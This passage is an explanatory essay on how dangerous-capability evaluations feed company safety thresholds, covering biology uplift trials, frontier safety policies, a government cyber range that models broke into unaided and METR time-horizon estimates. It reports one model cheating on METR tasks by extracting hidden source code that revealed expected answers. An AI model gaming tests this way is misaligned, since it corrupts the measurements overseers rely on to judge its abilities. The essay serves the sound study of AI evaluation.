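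Robots could let people run experiments without manual skill. In the ABC-Bench study, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn ordinary requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, and Turner notes that the work behind it doesn't measure how much a novice would gain. In such a laboratory, the staff have the tacit knowledge, and the person making the request may need very little of it.

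### What a trial can measure

These trials measure a model and its user together. If the users ask poor questions, the result understates what the model could do for someone more practised. The laboratory trial gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, but a determined person might spend months learning, or use tools that others have built around a model. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

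It also measured uplift only for novices. A trained biologist has better technique and can recognise bad advice, so the same model might help more, or add little to what the biologist already knows. METR notes that trials with experts will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

Trial results also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The essay published by METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks to test each new model in between. Each trial would then show how well the current benchmarks predict how much models help real people, which matters for companies whose biological thresholds refer to such help. But if a model's release can't be reversed, as when a developer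 publishes its weights, a trial that finishes months later comes too late.

A comparison of two groups still can't show whether a model helped by supplying facts or by reasoning about a participant's problem. A third group could receive the internet and a well-written handbook covering the same tasks. If that group did as well as the group with models, the knowledge alone would be enough to explain the uplift. If the group with models did better, the difference would probably come from the models adapting that knowledge to each person's questions and mistakes.

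## What safety thresholds need to know

Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, if their models become able to do certain dangerous things. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which such a promise takes effect. The company must use test results to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and the right decision can depend on how the model got its score.

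### Tripwires

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky set out the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release or further development until they are ready. Karnofsky calls this capability a tripwire. One of his examples is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of a model with that ability would have to prevent users from getting such help and thieves from stealing the model's weights.

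People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree to such a commitment. Someone who expects no model to reach the tripwire gives up very little by accepting it. But the commitment only works if the developer notices when a model reaches it. Developers can't check this directly by letting novices make weapons, so they have to rely on substitutes such as written tests, simulations and trials on harmless tasks.

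### What the policies cover

Companies often revise their policies, so a threshold's wording holds only for a particular version. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and models rated Critical also need them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) have similar thresholds under other names. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) lists the risks its signatories must assess, but leaves each developer to define its own measurable levels.

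The thresholds concern help given to people, tasks a model does unaided, or effects on the pace of AI research:

| Policy | Field | What crosses the threshold | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry | Giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Help |
| OpenAI, Critical | Biology and chemistry | Enabling experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making one "without human intervention" | Help or unaided work |
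| OpenAI, High | Cyber | Automating whole operations against fairly well-defended targets, or the finding and use of software flaws | Unaided work |
| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | Devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, among other criteria | Unaided work |
| OpenAI, High | AI research | Being as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Help |
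| OpenAI, Critical | AI research | Outperforming human research scientists, or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Unaided work or pace |
| Anthropic | Biology and chemistry | Significantly helping people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons | Help |
| Anthropic | AI research | Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top research teams | Unaided work or pace |
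| Google DeepMind | Biology and cyber | Helping attackers enough to add severe expected harm | Help |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | Substantially accelerating AI progress, or being able to replace any team of AI researchers at Google at similar cost | Pace or unaided work |
| EU code | Biology and cyber | Significantly lowering the barriers for attackers, or increasing the damage they can do | Help |

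Anthropic's version has no separate threshold for cyber attacks, though the company tests for them. The EU code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk.

None of these thresholds refers to parametric knowledge or skill, but their use of "known" and "new" reflects the difference. A model with a lot of knowledge and little skill might cross OpenAI's High threshold in biology by explaining published material, but not its Critical threshold in cyber, which requires a new attack.

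### Three models with the same score

Suppose a developer sets a safety threshold of 75% on written tests of virology, computer security and machine learning, and three models each exceed it with a score of 80%. The first model has memorised the tests. The second has little knowledge of the subjects but looks up the answers. The third hasn't memorised the answers and can't search for them, so it solves each problem from general principles.

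| Threshold | Memorised the test | Looks answers up | Solves new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a novice create a known biological threat | Not crossed: a real novice would ask other questions | Crossed only if it finds or explains what the novice could not | Probably crossed, if a novice can follow its advice |
| Attacks a hardened network in a new way, unaided | Not crossed | Not crossed, if nobody has published a way in | Possibly crossed: it would have to complete a whole attack |
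| Makes AI research several times faster | Not crossed | Probably not crossed: it mainly saves reading time | Unclear: experiments and computing also limit the pace |

In biology, the verdict is least certain for the model that looks answers up, because its help counts only if it goes beyond what the person could already get. OpenAI's framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial compared models with the internet of 2025, which may already have been more helpful than the 2021 tools. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but show no uplift in a new trial.

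A model that had memorised the whole virology literature, not just the test, might cross the biological threshold, because it could answer the novice's questions beyond those on the test. But memorisation wouldn't let it find an unpublished way into a network. A tester assessing help with known threats mainly has to distinguish knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the test, but recalling either isn't enough to cross a threshold that requires new work.

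### False alarms and missed alarms

The model that had memorised the tests caused a false alarm, which would lead its developer to delay a harmless model or add restrictions that legitimate biologists have to work around. A run of false alarms may also lead staff to discount a real one. Leaked questions make false alarms more likely. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, some of whose tasks had leaked, as an input to its framework.

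A missed alarm happens when a dangerous model scores below the safety threshold. The test may be faulty, for example because overly strict marking rejects correct answers, or the tester may not have brought out the model's best performance. The model may also have lacked something during the test that it can get later.

The two models from the half-life test show how this could happen. Both scored 0.45, but Model A knew most of the facts and reasoned poorly, while Model B knew half the facts and reasoned well. If the tripwire is at 0.6, both pass as safe. Suppose the developer then releases them with a search engine that finds every fact they lack. Their scores rise to 0.5 and 0.9, as they did when the tester printed the half-lives. Model A stays below the tripwire, but Model B is now far above it, even though neither model's weights have changed. Model B's original score accurately measured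 what it could do when it was tested, but didn't predict what it could do after release.

A search engine is only one way to supply the missing knowledge. A user can also paste documents into the prompt, and the biology models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text did well when given the relevant abstracts. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on the missing subject. Leading models have also begun to improve through practice on the board game in EBR-bench, so a model may work out the missing knowledge for itself during a long task.

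A developer can reduce this risk by testing the model with the facts and tools that a future user could give it. In the half-life example, that means measuring s directly instead of k × s. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, among other things. A fixed margin would have had to be very large to be enough in this example, because Model B's score doubled, while Model A's rose by only 0.05.

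### What a low score can rule out

The researchers behind WMDP cautioned that a low score is more informative than a high one, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 models could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Such help requires knowledge, so 95% of the dangerous models score above the cut-off on a virology test. Many harmless models also know the subject, and 60% of them score above it too. Then:

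P(dangerous | high score) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 54) ≈ 15%

P(dangerous | low score) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 36) ≈ 1.4%

A high score raises the probability only from 10% to 15%, while a low score cuts it from 10% to about 1.4%.

This reassurance disappears if elicitation is poor. Suppose that, because of clumsy prompts or refusals, only 60% of dangerous models score high, the same share as harmless ones. A low score then leaves the probability that a model is dangerous at 4 / (4 + 36), or 10%, where it started. Developers therefore often test a version of the model without its usual refusals. The low score also still has to apply after release. Testing a model without search shows little about what it can do with search, and even a careful test of a model with published weights may not cover what other people will train it to do.

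Although a high score can't prove danger, it can justify safeguards. If a missed alarm would be 20 times as costly as a false one, safeguards are worth adding whenever:

p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and the condition holds for any p above 1/21, or about 5%. By this rule, the developer should protect a model with a high score (p = 15%) and could release one with a low score (p = 1.4%) without extra protection. The factor of 20 is arbitrary, and a developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to choose a smaller one.

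Companies already act on suspicion in this way. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its biological threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company as "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. That wording commits OpenAI to the safeguards even without proof that a novice could succeed.

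Leading models now rarely score low on written tests of hazardous biology, so to learn more, developers need tests that a knowledgeable but harmless model would fail.

### A network with no planted way in

The UK government's AI Security Institute built such a test for cyber operations. Its ranges are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended network in which the institute had planted a route for models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a range with stronger security and no planted route.

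The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
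|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The design rules out the simplest kinds of recall and lookup. The models had no internet access, and no solution could have leaked into their training text, because the institute had never used the range before and the range had no intended solution. The models must have drawn on a great deal of stored knowledge about computer security, but they had to work out how it applied to a network they had never seen. The institute describes their work as "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before.

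Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that limit the result. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching it, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided being caught. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no passwords, so in effect they started as an intruder who already had a foothold. The next version will test breaking in separately from moving around inside.

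The institute concludes that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's criterion requires a new attack, carried out from start to finish, on a hardened target. The evidence is strongest for "new", because nobody had planted a route. It is weaker for "from start to finish", because the models started with a foothold, and for "hardened", because a real company with defences this good would probably have people watching them who might stop an attack. However, the rating doesn't depend on this range alone.

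Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence about this network. If the true success rate were 78%, 12 straight successes would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. But all the runs were on one network, and a thousand more runs on it would not show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on a different one. The institute would need more networks to measure that, and they are slow to build.

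GPT-5.6 Sol's failures fit OpenAI's decision to treat it as High rather than Critical. They don't rule out success under other conditions, since the institute notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped. The institute also calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling".

The safeguards belong to the "then" part of the commitment. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on higher-risk cybersecurity help, and that it vets users who want broader access. The test shows that OpenAI needs those limits, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

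### Research ability is getting harder to measure

For AI research, it is hard to build any test that still has room at the top. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, by the time it takes people, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

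Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. To estimate h well, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026, leading models could do nearly all of METR's existing tasks, so the estimate depended on about a dozen long ones.

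The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much such an estimate can depend on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimated time horizon was about 11 hours. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

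The right figure depends on how the model got its answers. A model that copied a hidden answer in a 100-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 100 hours of research, although it has shown some skill at breaking out of a test. METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had also put Sol below its High threshold.

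METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Two specialists attempting each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would work 3,200 hours in total, and models may have mastered the tasks by the time the results are in.

A program can't mark the open-ended tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations in one task and rated philosophical arguments in another. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the proposed evaluations clearly useful, and that models were worse than people at rating the arguments. On tasks that a program can check, models kept improving exponentially.

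This is the same contrast as between the agents that improved a measurable result and those that had to decide what a good result would be. It makes a high time horizon hard to interpret as a sign of automated research. Reinforcement learning gives models a lot of practice on checkable tasks, so part of the increase in time horizons may come from skill at that kind of task, and the ability to choose what to investigate may lag behind. But a company could speed up its research a great deal by automating only the checkable parts.

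Some thresholds avoid this uncertainty because they concern the pace of research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure that pace with access to the company's internal information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

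A doubling would fall short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires research to go five times as fast as in 2024, but it might well count as "substantially" faster under Google DeepMind's wording. Both comparisons are only illustrative, since the measurement was of Anthropic, but they show that whether a threshold is met can depend on the required speedup, which OpenAI specifies and Google DeepMind leaves vague. Outsiders can't check the finding very far because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers.

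Trials with researchers can measure part of the effect. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from using a newer model on one well-defined task, not the gain over working without AI. It is also weak evidence about the pace of a whole laboratory, where researchers also wait for experiments and argue about what to try.

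AI models can perform much better on tests than in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report from internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the comparison converts one index into another, but only an enormous conversion error could explain the whole difference.

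In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that companies also track their own internal operations. Their measures include how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff, and how often AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions. None of these depends on whether a model recalls or reasons, but each can change for reasons other than automation. For example, a company may spend a larger share on computing because chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together.

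### Outcomes or causes

One view is that a threshold should refer only to outcomes. A weapon does the same harm whether the model recited the instructions or worked them out. The boundary between knowledge and skill also moves with what a tester supplies, so it is a poor basis for a rule that companies have to apply consistently. And if a policy exempted memorised knowledge, a developer could excuse almost any alarming result, and outsiders who can't see the training text would have trouble proving the excuse wrong.

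The opposing view is that nobody can observe the outcome that matters before a model is released. Testers have to predict performance on other tasks from a sample, and they need to know what caused a score to do that. If GPT-6.2 Astra had followed a planted route that appears in a textbook, its twelve successes would be much weaker evidence of how it would perform on other networks.

Knowing why scores rose also helps predict how the next model will perform. In its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated trends to estimate the risk from six months of further development. That estimate would hold only if the trend did not break dramatically. If scores rose because questions leaked, the trend does not measure the models' ability, whereas gains from better reasoning may carry over to untested subjects.

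Waiting for the outcome can also defeat the purpose of a tripwire. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research combines two indicators: a research agent better than human scientists and a fivefold increase in pace. OpenAI calls the increase a lagging indicator because the company could confirm it only after it had lasted several months. The agent is a leading indicator, but to recognise such an agent, a tester has to judge whether its results come from skill that will last.

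The two views are largely compatible. A company can define its threshold by outcomes and use evidence about causes to estimate whether a model will produce them. The views conflict when a developer wants to treat a high score as less worrying because of how the model got it. The outcome view prevents developers from explaining away high scores, but it can raise false alarms that the cause view would avoid. A reasonable compromise is to require the developer to show that the model scores low on a retest with new questions and with the facts and tools that users could supply.

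The cause also affects which safeguards will work. Filtering and unlearning target facts stored in a model, so they do little to limit a model like B, which can look up facts it lacks. Its developer would have to control what the model can search for, who can use it and what they can ask it to do.
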